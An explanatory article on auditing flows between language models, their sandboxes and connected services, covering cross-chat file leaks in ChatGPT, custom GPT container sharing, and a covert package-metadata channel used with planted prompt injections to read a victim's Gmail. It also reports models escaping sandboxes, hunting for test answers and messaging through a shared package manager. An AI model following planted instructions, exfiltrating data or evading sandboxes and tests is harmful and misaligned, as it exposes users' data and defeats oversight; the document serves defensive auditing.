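# Missing constraints between a language model and its sandbox: how these vulnerabilities arise and how to audit for them

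## What a missing constraint between a model and its sandbox is

An AI assistant that can run code or handle files consists of a language model joined to ordinary software. The model produces text, and the software stores the user's files, runs the code the model writes, fetches web pages and displays the answer. This code usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container, a virtual machine or a restricted process. The sandbox protects the host, the machine or service outside it.

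Security failures in these assistants often happen even though each program works as designed, because no one set a rule for what may pass between the programs. A missing constraint is a rule of this kind that the security of the whole system depends on but nothing enforces.

### One request, from upload to answer

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks which region lost the most revenue. The application stores the file where code in the sandbox can read it. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT writes Python for some tasks like this and runs it in a notebook environment that keeps its state between steps. OpenAI offers developers a similar container, which it describes as a fully sandboxed virtual machine. The container can hold files that users upload and files that the code generates.

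The model only receives and produces text, so it cannot open the spreadsheet without another program, the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation and its arguments. For the spreadsheet, the operation is "run Python" and the argument is a few lines of code that load the file and total the revenue by region. The harness sends the code to the sandbox, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call.

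Claude follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a tool call as a request that the developer's code or Anthropic's servers must execute, with the model receiving only the tool's description and its result. The frontend, the program that displays the conversation, handles the last step and may turn links in the answer into images.

By then, data had crossed several interfaces, the points where data or commands pass between components: from the user into the sandbox, from the harness to the model, from the model to the sandbox and back, and from the model to the screen. The code ran with whatever access the sandbox gave it. Any text the code printed from the spreadsheet's cells went to the model in the same prompt as the user's question, no matter who had typed that text into the spreadsheet.

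### Objects, actions, interactions and constraints

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formally described this kind of flaw in *A New Era in LLM Security*. They studied ChatGPT with GPT-4 and plugins (outside tools the model could call) and limited their claims to that system. They used ideas from information flow control, a branch of computer security that labels data by sensitivity and forbids certain flows, such as those from a confidential source to a public destination.

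Their account has four terms. *Objects* are the language model and the facilities around it, such as the sandbox, frontend, web tools and plugins. An *action* happens within a single object, which takes an input, processes it and produces an output. An *interaction* is a one-way transmission of information from one object to another, written Cᵢ → Cⱼ. A tool call and its result are therefore two interactions, and they may need different rules. A *constraint* is a restriction on an action or interaction.

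In the spreadsheet example, writing the Python code is an action by the model, and passing that code to the sandbox is an interaction. Wu and colleagues do not list the harness among their objects, but it is the program that carries the interactions, so it is a natural place for rules about them.

Constraints add up along a path. If the model produces an output d₁ under a rule r₁, and a rule r₂ governs its passage to the next object, then d₁ is subject to both rules when it arrives. Without r₂, the next object receives whatever r₁ allowed, and the safety of the path depends on the model alone.

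From these definitions Wu and colleagues draw three principles for an analysis:

1. Examine every layer, meaning the model's own actions and its interactions with each of the other components.
2. At each layer, ask whether the constraint that security requires exists.
3. Where a constraint exists, ask whether it is robust, that is, whether it holds against someone who tries to get round it.

Robustness needs a separate question because most rules about what a model may write sit in its training or in the instructions it receives with the prompt. The model's output varies with its input, so these rules are liable to fail some of the time, whereas a permission check in code applies the same way whatever the model writes.

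Wu and colleagues left out flaws inside the other components, such as a bug in a web browser, and flaws in exchanges between those components when the model takes no part. This keeps the method manageable, but someone auditing a finished product would want a wider scope. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a missing rule that this scope excludes because the model was not involved. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, read a project's settings at startup and could execute a command from them before asking the user whether to trust the folder.

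Another weakness of this account is that Wu and colleagues identify the "necessary" constraints, from which the method begins, case by case, by describing a harm and inferring the rule that would prevent it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a firmer basis in a permission graph, which records which source may access or influence which other. For instance, user A may access A's calendar but not B's. A missing constraint is then a flow that the graph forbids but nothing blocks, although someone still has to draw the graph.

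### Missing constraint, weak constraint, isolation defect

A missing constraint is easy to confuse with two other faults that can produce the same damage.

Wu and colleagues got GPT-4 to output links to 50 external images with sexual, violent or otherwise objectionable content, and the frontend displayed all 50. This was a missing constraint because no rule governed the content of images on the path from the model to the screen. They also found a missing constraint between chats, where files from one chat stayed readable from another.

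A weak constraint is an existing rule that someone can bypass. For example, GPT-4 asked for the user's confirmation before carrying out an instruction it had read on a web page. Wu and colleagues showed that the page itself could supply the confirmation, because nothing checked that it came from the user.

An isolation defect is a bug in the software that forms the sandbox. For example, a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, might contain a memory error that lets code inside a virtual machine write to the host. Engineers had implemented a rule against touching the host, but their code was faulty, so the remedy is a patch from the hypervisor's maintainers.

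You can usually tell a missing constraint from the other two by asking whether the existing rule, applied perfectly, would have stopped the harm. The confirmation rule, applied perfectly, would have stopped the web page, and a correct hypervisor would have kept the code off the host, so neither case is a missing constraint. Anthropic describes a harder case, in which data left the sandbox of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, through a permitted destination, Anthropic's own service, but under an attacker's account. The rule on destinations did exactly what it stated, although one could call it weak because the attacker got past it. The system lacked a rule about whose account could receive the data, and the engineers added one.

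In the same account, Anthropic reports that the hypervisor and two other established isolation tools, gVisor and seccomp, had been dependable across its products, while a proxy its own engineers had built failed. This suggests that an audit of the sandbox software alone would have missed the fault in the proxy. The account is one company's description of its own systems, so it does not show that isolation defects are rare elsewhere.

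### Why testing each component misses it

A component test compares one program with that program's specification. A missing constraint appears in nobody's specification, so every component can pass.

Codex shows how this can happen. Bolin explains that its sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Other tools, such as those connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside tools to a model), must enforce their own limits. Separate tests could confirm that the shell tool cannot write outside the permitted folders and that an MCP file server reads and writes correctly, but the assembled assistant might still write to any folder the server can reach. OpenAI states this division openly, and the design is defensible. The division becomes a missing constraint when the person who installs the server assumes that the sandbox covers it.

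The order of events adds to the difficulty. In an ordinary program, a developer can usually tell from the code what order operations will run in. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on how AI agents hand authority to one another, points out that an agent's sequence of tool calls is not fixed in advance and depends on a context that includes untrusted data. Siu and colleagues add that actions which are safe individually can combine into a violation. For example, reading a private file and sending a message may each be fine, but a message sent after reading the file can leak its contents.

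### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a fault of this kind in software unrelated to AI. Hardy calls his account a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

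The user had no right to modify the billing file, but the compiler did, and the user got the compiler to modify it for him. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler acted for both the user who ran it and the operators who had licensed it, and it had no way to keep their authority separate. He couldn't blame any single line of code. The output routine was correct until someone added the permission, a change made elsewhere for a good reason. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

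Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the operators would give it one for the statistics file, and the compiler would have to specify which one it was using. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

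Like the compiler, an assistant with tools acts with access that the user and the operator have given it, and it reads text from people who have no such access. Those people can use the assistant's access through prompt injection, which is text in a file, a web page or a tool result that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

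David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers can prevent that attack completely, because a database engine can treat a given input as data and never as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no such division between instructions and data. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers should limit what a confused model can do, since they may never be able to prevent the confusion. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is data, makes the confusion harder to cause but doesn't rule it out.

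*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out three differences from Hardy's case. A model's choice depends on its prompt and on probability, whereas the compiler followed fixed code. Authority passes through a chain of people, programs and other agents. The hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler's user made an explicit request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the limit that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling, but it has no way to detect that the request came from an email.

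The model holds no credentials in such a system, so the confusion can occur only if a harness executes what the model proposes. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for the missing check in the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limited which tools the model could call, but by default none checked whether a call was permissible with the specific values in it, such as the account that would receive a payment. Developers can add that check themselves, so the finding concerns systems where nobody has. Mellafe Zuvic did not test any live service.

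Models vary widely in how often they propose such calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion test of 27 models in which injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in about 60 percent of trials and the 15 flagship models in about 19 percent, though one flagship never attempted it. The comparison has no confidence interval, and attempts under test conditions do not measure how often real systems are breached.

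Some definitions of prompt injection count any instruction inside data as an attack. Siu and colleagues object that a user may want the assistant to follow instructions in a document, and that a filter built on this broad definition blocks legitimate work. They define an indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source *and* the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This definition is more accurate but harder to apply, because the harness would have to identify which text caused an action. They treat that ability as an ideal that real defences can only approximate.

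### Three sources of a harmful request

Prompt injection is one cause of harmful tool calls. Anthropic distinguishes three sources of risk. The user may direct the assistant to do something harmful, either out of malice or by running a command they do not understand. A third party may reach the model through content it reads. Or the model may take a harmful action nobody requested, by misreading the situation or by choosing a route to its goal that no one foresaw.

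Anthropic has observed its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors but to become better at "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". A missing constraint can therefore matter even when there is no attacker.

The sources can be hard to tell apart from inside the system. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a plausible email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. A third party had written the instruction, but it reached the model as the user's own words, so a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes would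 not have caught it.

A constraint enforced in code on the flow itself works regardless of what prompted the action. If credentials never enter the sandbox, code in the sandbox cannot send them out, whether the attempt originated with a careless user, a hostile web page or the model itself. However, such a constraint cannot distinguish a file deletion that the user wanted from one that an attacker intended. A boundary around a folder treats both the same way and protects only the files outside it.

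## The sandbox file case: files readable from a different chat

In ChatGPT with GPT-4, a user could upload several files and ask for one document that combined them. The model would write code that read everything in the sandbox's upload folder, so the user didn't have to name each file, but the combined document could also include other files in the folder. Wu and colleagues found that the folder could still hold files from a chat the user had deleted.

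### A file that outlasted its chat

Wu and colleagues thought security required a rule making files uploaded in one chat inaccessible from any unrelated chat. They then checked whether ChatGPT had such a rule.

1. They uploaded a file called "secret.txt" in a first chat and asked ChatGPT to keep it in its file system.
2. They closed the first chat and deleted it.
3. They opened a second chat on another device and asked for a list of the files in the upload folder.

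The list included "secret.txt". The second chat ran on another device, so data left in the first browser could not explain the result. The file was still on OpenAI's servers and still available to the same user. Because no rule prevented this access, Wu and colleagues did not need their usual next step of trying to bypass one.

The paper describes a harm that requires no attacker. A user uploads a confidential file, finishes the work and deletes the chat, believing that this also deletes the file. Later, the user uploads a few public datasets in a new chat and asks ChatGPT to merge all the files in the folder. The confidential file is still there, so the code includes it in the merged document, which the user then shares with others. The model wrote correct code and the sandbox ran it correctly, so neither log would show anything wrong.

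Wu and colleagues reported the file listing that makes this scenario possible, but did not report carrying it out. The test shows only that a user could reach their own file, although the paper's statement that "a user from a separate chat session" could gain unauthorised access could be taken to mean a stranger. The paper does not give the time between the two chats, so the test does not establish how long a file could survive.

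They class the missing rule as a constraint on the interaction between the model and the sandbox. Telling the model to leave old files alone would be a poor way to enforce this rule. The model may see a list of file names with nothing to show which chat each came from, and code can read a whole folder without naming any files. The software that assigns a sandbox to a chat can enforce the rule better, because it can identify the chat and provide an empty folder.

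Deleting a chat's files needs its own rule, because the files are in the sandbox and removing the chat from the user's list doesn't affect them unless a program also deletes them. A service could give each chat a separate folder but keep those folders for years, or it could use one folder for all chats and remove a chat's files when the user deletes the chat. Either design would have prevented the merged document in Wu and colleagues' scenario, but only separate folders would help a user who hadn't deleted the first chat.

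### One container for ChatGPT and every custom GPT

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found the same fault in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, files and tools and can publish for others to use. He described it on his blog, Embrace The Red, in *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs*. Code Interpreter is OpenAI's name for the tool that runs code in the sandbox.

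Rehberger uploaded a test file in an ordinary ChatGPT chat and noted the hostname, a computer's name on a network. He then opened a chat with a custom GPT that had Code Interpreter switched on. The hostname was the same, and the test file was in the folder, where the GPT could read or overwrite it. Each user had a separate container, but all of that user's chats and GPTs shared it. This probably also explains what Wu and colleagues saw.

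The container reset after a period of inactivity, deleting everything in it. Rehberger could not determine how long that period was. Users could not reset the container themselves, and a command that had once seemed to force a reset no longer worked. They could still ask Code Interpreter to delete individual files, but would only think to do so if they knew the files were there.

Sharing a container with a custom GPT is more serious than sharing one between two ordinary chats because a second party gains access. When one person's ordinary chats share a folder, the person reading the old file is its owner, and harm depends on a later mistake or on hostile text entering the later chat. A custom GPT comes with its builder's instructions, which the user usually hasn't read and which influence the code that runs in the user's container. In Rehberger's example, someone uploads a spreadsheet of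 personal finances to ChatGPT for analysis and later tries a third-party GPT, which then has full access to the spreadsheet. The builder has no right to open that file, but the builder's GPT runs in a container with access to it, much as Hardy's compiler had access that its user lacked.

Rehberger concludes that a malicious builder could steal files. His demonstration showed that the GPT could reach them, but theft would also require a way for the GPT to send them to the builder. A GPT could overwrite files without one, for example by changing a figure in the spreadsheet. The user might later ask ChatGPT to analyse the altered file with no reason to suspect the change.

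Files belonging to GPT builders were also exposed. Builders can give a GPT knowledge files, which are documents it consults when answering. When the GPT used Code Interpreter, the system copied these files into the user's shared container, where every other GPT that person used could read them. If a company had built a private GPT around internal documents, an employee who also used a stranger's GPT could therefore expose those documents to it.

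Rehberger reported the fault to OpenAI in early November 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem but did not answer his later questions about progress. He published after the customary 90-day disclosure period had passed, and OpenAI addressed the fault in May 2024.

By the time he published, OpenAI appeared to have made one change, leaving Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs. This protects builders who have knowledge files but don't need to run code. It does little to protect users, because a malicious builder can turn the tool on.

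Rehberger recommended a separate container for every GPT session and an automatic search for GPTs with hidden or malicious instructions. Separate containers are the stronger measure because they work whatever the instructions contain, while a search can miss carefully worded instructions. They also seem to have been practical at the time, since Rehberger observed that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, did not appear to share anything in its container between chats.

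His update on the fix doesn't describe its design. Giving each GPT its own container would stop a third-party GPT from reading the user's files, but two ordinary chats could still share a folder, so an auditor would have to test both cases.

### Knowledge files inside the right session

Better separation between sessions would not protect knowledge files from the person who is using the GPT. Xinyue Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this exposure in *When GPT Spills the Tea*. They collected descriptive metadata from 651,022 GPTs, traced how data about knowledge files moved through the service, and analysed the responses of a much smaller number of GPTs. Once Code Interpreter was active, 95.95 percent of their attempts to download the original knowledge files succeeded. This is not the share of the 651,022 GPTs that leaked their files.

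Rehberger's account suggests why the rate was so high. Code Interpreter needs the files on its disk to work on them, and the person in the chat can direct it. A builder might expect a GPT to answer questions from a handbook without giving users the handbook itself, but code in the sandbox can read the entire file, and an instruction to the model cannot reliably enforce that expectation.

In this case the container belongs to the right user and session, and the fault is in which files the system puts there. If a builder wants users to get answers from the files but not the files themselves, the files need to stay outside the sandbox, in a service that returns only passages. Even then, a user could reassemble much of the text by asking for one passage after another. Whether the download counts as a vulnerability also depends on what OpenAI had promised builders.

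### A package service that accounts shared

Each of these exposures happened inside a single user's containers. In 2026 researchers at the security company Check Point found a way to pass data between containers of different ChatGPT accounts. They published it on 8 September as *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*. The Russian news site CNews dates the discovery to June (*Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT*, 2026).

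OpenAI had given the containers no direct access to the internet and no connection to one another. Code often depends on packages, which are software written by other people, so OpenAI let the containers download them from an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing and distributing packages. Every container could reach this installation.

Artifactory also lets clients attach properties to stored items. A property is a named value, normally used for a note about a package. The credentials in each container were there for fetching packages, but they also let code change some of these properties, according to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*. The researchers wrote a test value on a cached file from one account and read it from another. According to passages quoted in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers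 read Gmail messages*, the value was readable moments later, and the researchers could split larger data into pieces and reassemble them on the other side. They compared the metadata to a "shared clipboard".

To access a victim's data through the clipboard, an attacker first had to plant an instruction telling the victim's session to check it. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) lists three ways to do this. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, continue a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration.

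In Check Point's demonstration, the victim then sent an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, collected a command that the attacker had left in the metadata. It followed the command by reading email through the victim's connected Gmail account, and it wrote the result back to the metadata for the attacker's container to pick up. Its answer did not mention any of this. According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), a small label reading "Talked to Gmail" appeared, but only after ChatGPT had read the mail, so the victim had no chance to refuse.

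The planted instruction had to reach the victim first, and the attacker could then obtain only what the victim's session could already reach, such as the conversation, the files in the container and any connected services. As IlSoftware.it points out, an attacker could not choose an account and open its mailbox, so headlines about strangers reading Gmail make the flaw sound broader than it was. The channel was no longer available when Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the Artifactory installation.

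The attack combined a planted instruction, a session with access to private mail and a route between accounts. Nobody can count on the model to ignore every planted instruction, but users can reduce the session's access, as eSecurity Planet advises, by disconnecting services or choosing the "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts. Only OpenAI could close the route between accounts. Credentials that could read packages but not write properties would have closed the route Check Point used, whatever the model had read.

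This was a missing constraint, not an isolation defect. The rule against direct connections between containers held, and even a flawless container would have allowed the same exchange. OpenAI had restricted which systems a container could contact, but not what it could leave for other containers at a destination they all shared.

Monitoring internet traffic could also have missed the September exchange, because the attacker needed no outside server and could collect the data from within another ChatGPT account. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a separate leak in March, in which data left the sandbox for the public internet through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses.

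A shared package service can become a channel between sandboxes even when no one plants an instruction. IlSoftware.it compares Check Point's finding with an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026. During internal security evaluations, research models worked in sandboxes that were supposed to limit communication between agents. The models wrote files to an internal package manager and used it as a shared message board. That incident involved experimental agents and different vulnerabilities, so it does not confirm Check Point's result, but in both cases supposedly separate sandboxes could write to the same service.

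### Which identity separates each store

Each of these cases involved a store, a place where data remains after the code that wrote it has finished. For every store that sandbox code can reach, an auditor should find out which identity, if any, the software uses to decide whose data to return, such as the account, the session or the GPT. An auditor can't tell this from a diagram showing "isolated containers", because Rehberger's container was isolated from other users but still open to every GPT its owner tried.

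The separation is fine-grained enough if everyone who can influence the code on one side is entitled to read and change what the other side has stored. Two accounts that share writable metadata fail this test, as do a user's private chat and a stranger's GPT that share a disk. Two chats belonging to the same person can also fail it. If one of them reads a hostile web page, the page's author may influence that chat's code through prompt injection and could then reach files left over from the other chat. Separating disks only by account is therefore not enough for an assistant that reads outside content, unless the user has chosen to share the files.

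Some sharing between chats is deliberate. *HackedGPT*, from the security company Tenable, describes how ChatGPT's memory feature keeps facts about the user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. The feature is on by default and can store details the user never asked it to keep. Memory is only useful if sessions share it, so it shouldn't be separated by session, but an auditor still has to find out whether a third-party GPT can read it or add to it.

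The table applies the check to the stores in these cases. The disk and package-service rows describe ChatGPT as the researchers found it, before OpenAI's changes. "Test" marks a point an auditor would have to establish by experiment.

| Store | What separated the data | What should separate it | What deletion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk, between two ordinary chats | Account | Session, unless the user chooses to share | Deleting the chat left the file |
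| Disk, between ChatGPT and custom GPTs | Account | Session and GPT | An idle reset removed all files, and users could delete single files through Code Interpreter. Deleting the GPT chat: test |
| Knowledge files copied to the disk | Account of the person using the GPT | GPT, with originals kept outside the sandbox if users may not have them | An idle reset removed the copies. Removing the file from the GPT: test |
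| Cached packages | Nothing, since accounts drew on the same service | Nothing for public packages that containers can only read; account for private ones | Test |
| Package metadata | Nothing | Account and session, or no write access from containers | Deleting a chat: test. OpenAI later retired the whole service |
| Memory | Not the session; account and GPT: test | Account, and GPT where an outsider built it | Deleting the chat and deleting the memory: test each |

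The two package rows show that one service can need more than one answer. Sharing a cached copy of a public library is harmless if no container can alter it, and it saves each container from needing its own copy. But the properties attached to that library were writable, so containers could use them to leave messages for each other. An auditor who recorded the whole service as "package downloads, read-only" would have described its purpose correctly but missed the write permission on the properties.

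The deletion column needs similar care because by "delete" a user may mean removing a chat, removing a file, resetting a container or erasing a memory. These are separate operations, and one may leave the others' data untouched. Resetting a container when it is idle doesn't replace deletion on request, because the user cannot tell when the reset will happen. The auditor has to check the store itself from another session. Wu and colleagues found the surviving file this way after the chat that had held it was gone from the user's screen.

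## Listing every flow between the model and what it can reach

An audit begins with a list of flows, the one-way passages of data or commands that Wu and colleagues call interactions. The auditor writes down each place that should have a rule, then checks whether it has one.

### Components, pairs and rows

1. Name the components. Anything that stores data or acts under its own credentials counts as one.
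2. Write out every ordered pair of components. With n components there are n(n − 1) pairs, counting A → B and B → A separately.
3. Note what passes along each pair, or write "none".
4. Give each flow a row and fill in the six columns below.
5. Mark a row as a finding if nothing enforces the constraint it needs.

The columns are:

- *Who chooses the value.* For anything the model writes, this includes everyone whose text was in the prompt.
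- *Whose authority executes it.* This is the account or credential under which the receiving component acts. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems*, advises Amazon's cloud customers to catalogue the identities their programs use, such as service accounts, API keys and delegation tokens. That catalogue supplies most of the entries.
- *What it can read or change.*
- *Which constraint it needs.*
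- *Where that constraint is enforced:* in code, by the model, or nowhere.
- *What evidence shows it.*

If one party chooses the value and another party's authority executes it, the flow resembles Hardy's compiler, and its constraint deserves a closer look.

*Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a useful scale for the reading and changing column. It sorts tools by whether they can only read, write within limits, or write freely, and by whether they work in a trusted environment. The scale has a gap, because a tool that only reads can still disclose data. If the model chooses the address of a web page it requests, it can put private text in that address. The column should therefore also record what a request reveals to whoever receives it.

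### A document assistant with six components

A hypothetical assistant summarises and edits a user's documents. Its components are a language model, a sandbox for the model's code, a file store, a package mirror that supplies the sandbox with copies of public software, a connector to the user's mailbox, and the user's screen. The harness carries most of the data between them. It isn't listed as a component because it would contain many of the rules, but an auditor should add it if it keeps logs or credentials that another component can read.

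Six components form 30 ordered pairs. According to the design document, 15 of them carry data. In this grid, each row is a sender and each column is a receiver.

| From / to | Model | Sandbox | File store | Package mirror | Mail connector | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | – | Code | None | None | Searches, outgoing mail | Answers |
| Sandbox | Printed output | – | Saved files | Package requests | None | None |
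| File store | Document text | Mounted files | – | None | Attachments to send | Previews, downloads |
| Package mirror | None | Packages | None | – | None | None |
| Mail connector | Messages | None | Received attachments | None | – | None |
| Screen | Questions | None | Uploads | None | None | – |

The inventory below covers nine of those flows and one that the auditor found from inside the sandbox.

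| Flow | Who chooses the value | Whose authority | Can read or change | Constraint needed | Where enforced | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen → file store: upload | User | User's account | Adds a file | Only the user's own folder | Code | A second test account could not see the file |
| Model → sandbox: code | Model, and anyone whose text it read | Sandbox's restricted account | Everything inside the sandbox | No access to the host | Code | Sandbox settings; attempts from inside failed |
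| File store → sandbox: mounted files | Harness | Store's service account | All the user's past uploads | Only this session's files | **Empty: finding** | A test file from an earlier session was there |
| Sandbox → file store: saved files | Model's code | Sandbox's store credential | Adds results | Originals stay unchanged | Code | An attempt to overwrite an upload failed |
| Sandbox → package mirror: requests | Model's code | One credential for all sandboxes | Reads packages, writes notes on them | Read only | **Empty: finding** | The credential's permissions include writing |
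| Mail connector → model: messages | Anyone who writes to the user | User's mailbox grant | Whole mailbox | Text in a message cannot authorise an action | Model | Standing instructions only |
| Model → mail connector: outgoing mail | Model, and anyone whose text it read | User's mailbox grant | Sends mail as the user | User approves recipient and content | Model | Standing instructions only |
| File store → mail connector: attachments | Model names the file | Connector's service account | Every customer's files | The user may read this file | **Empty: finding** | The connector's code opens any file named |
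| Model → screen: answer | Model, and anyone whose text it read | User's browser | Loads images from web addresses | Approved addresses only | Code | A test image from elsewhere did not load |
| Sandbox → mail connector: undocumented | Model's code | User's mailbox grant | Whatever the grant allows | No such flow | **Empty: finding** | The sandbox's settings held a mailbox credential |

The attachment row shows why authority needs its own column. The design document describes this flow as an ordinary feature, "attach a file". But the connector opens the file under a service account that can read every customer's folder, and its code never checks whether the user may read that file. If the model supplied the wrong file name, by mistake or because it followed instructions in a stranger's message, the connector could attach another customer's document.

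The two "model" entries offer some protection, but they are less reliable than the "code" entries. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) draw the same distinction in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, where they suggest asking of any agentic system which controls are deterministic and which depend on the model's behaviour. Their employer, Pillar Security, sells monitoring for such systems, but the question is still useful.

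Some evidence suggests that an instruction may guarantee little. Zhang, Cui and colleagues evaluated 199 popular applications built on language models and judged 178 of them potentially affected by unclear limits on what they could do. Seventeen carried out malicious tasks without any adversarial rewording of the request. Applications with better-designed prompts tended to be more robust, so an instruction belongs in the inventory, but it can't be the only entry for a flow that sends mail as the user.

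### Flows that the design document omits

An auditor should also check the 15 cells marked "none". A design document usually describes what engineers built for the product, but many flows come with the operating system, the cloud provider or a convenience feature.

Four places are visible from inside the sandbox:

- Mounts are folders from outside that appear in the sandbox. A listing of them shows which files are present and whether code can write to them.
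- Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts. They often hold credentials, and in the example one of them gave the sandbox the mailbox grant.
- Name resolution, or DNS, may still carry data out of a sandbox that cannot open an outside connection, as in the March leak from ChatGPT.
- Metadata services answer requests from programs on a rented cloud machine. They supply the machine's settings and sometimes temporary credentials.

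Tools outside the sandbox can also reach such internal services. *MCP Security Considerations* (Mohiuddin) collects public reports about MCP servers that fetch web pages for a model. These servers pass an address to their web client without checking where it leads, so the request can reach an internal service. Another reported server controls a browser and could also expose sites where the user was logged in. The reports come from issue trackers and don't measure how many servers are affected, but they show why an auditor should check which network each tool that fetches addresses makes its requests from.

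Caches, background indexers and link previews are harder to find because they don't appear in a list of programs running in the sandbox. They run elsewhere, often after the model's turn has ended. A cache may keep a copy of a file that the user has deleted. An indexer reads new documents to make them searchable, usually under its own account, and may later return their text to a model. A mail program may fetch a linked page to show its title, which sends a request to the page's owner before anyone clicks the link.

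The auditor can look for them from the other end. A test document with a unique phrase and a link to the auditor's own web server is harmless, and over the following days the auditor can search for the phrase and see which machines request the link. A similar marker, often called a canary, appears in guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes its purpose there as detecting agents that have reached something outside their intended bounds. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

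### The documented design and the observed one

After looking from inside the sandbox, the auditor should make a second copy of the grid that records only what someone observed. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* shows how much detail observation can add. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's code runs in a notebook environment. Park, a researcher at Trend Micro, examined the running programs and found a web server inside the container that accepted uploads, returned files, and exchanged code and results with OpenAI's servers. His diagram of the parts outside the container is an inference from what that server could do.

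An auditor with only the notebook description might write one row for "code in, result out". With Park's description, the auditor would write separate rows for uploads, downloads, code and error messages. The distinction mattered in June 2024, when a spreadsheet with a hyperlink caused an error in the notebook. The web server handled the error badly, and the user saw only a generic message. OpenAI patched the flaw that December.

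Park also points out that code can leave a program running in the background after the model's turn ends. It could alter documents the user uploads later in the same session, which he says can last several hours. A row for saved files should therefore cover everything the sandbox can do while it exists, including between tool calls.

The two grids can differ by much more than a missing web server. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations during security evaluations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, attributes this partly to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The test machines had a live internet connection, but the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A documented grid would have had "none" in the cell from the sandbox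 to the internet. The evaluators would have found the error by sending one request from inside the sandbox to a server they owned.

A flow that appears only in the observed grid gets a row, even if it looks harmless. If a flow is only in the documented grid, it may be switched off or may run under conditions the auditor hasn't encountered, so its row should stay until someone finds out which. The receiving system's log is better evidence than the assistant's own account. As TechRadar's contributor argues, the receiving system writes that log itself, and the log should be kept where the agent cannot reach it.

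### How finely to split, and when to repeat the work

Every extra component makes the grid longer. Seven components give 42 pairs and twelve give 132, though most pairs will have no flow between them. A component is worth splitting when its parts act under different authority, belong to different owners, or have different readers. The mail connector could be split into a reader and a sender, but two rows for the same component record the difference just as well and keep the grid at 30 pairs. Splitting is better if the reader and the sender hold separate credentials.

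Merging too many flows into one row is the more dangerous mistake, because the row can hide a write permission, as it would have in the Check Point case.

Adding a tool or connector to a system of six components creates 12 new pairs. It also makes existing rows out of date. Before the document assistant had a mail connector, only the user and whoever wrote the uploaded documents could influence its code. With the connector, anyone who can email the user can influence it too. The auditor therefore has to reread the "who chooses the value" column for everything the model writes.

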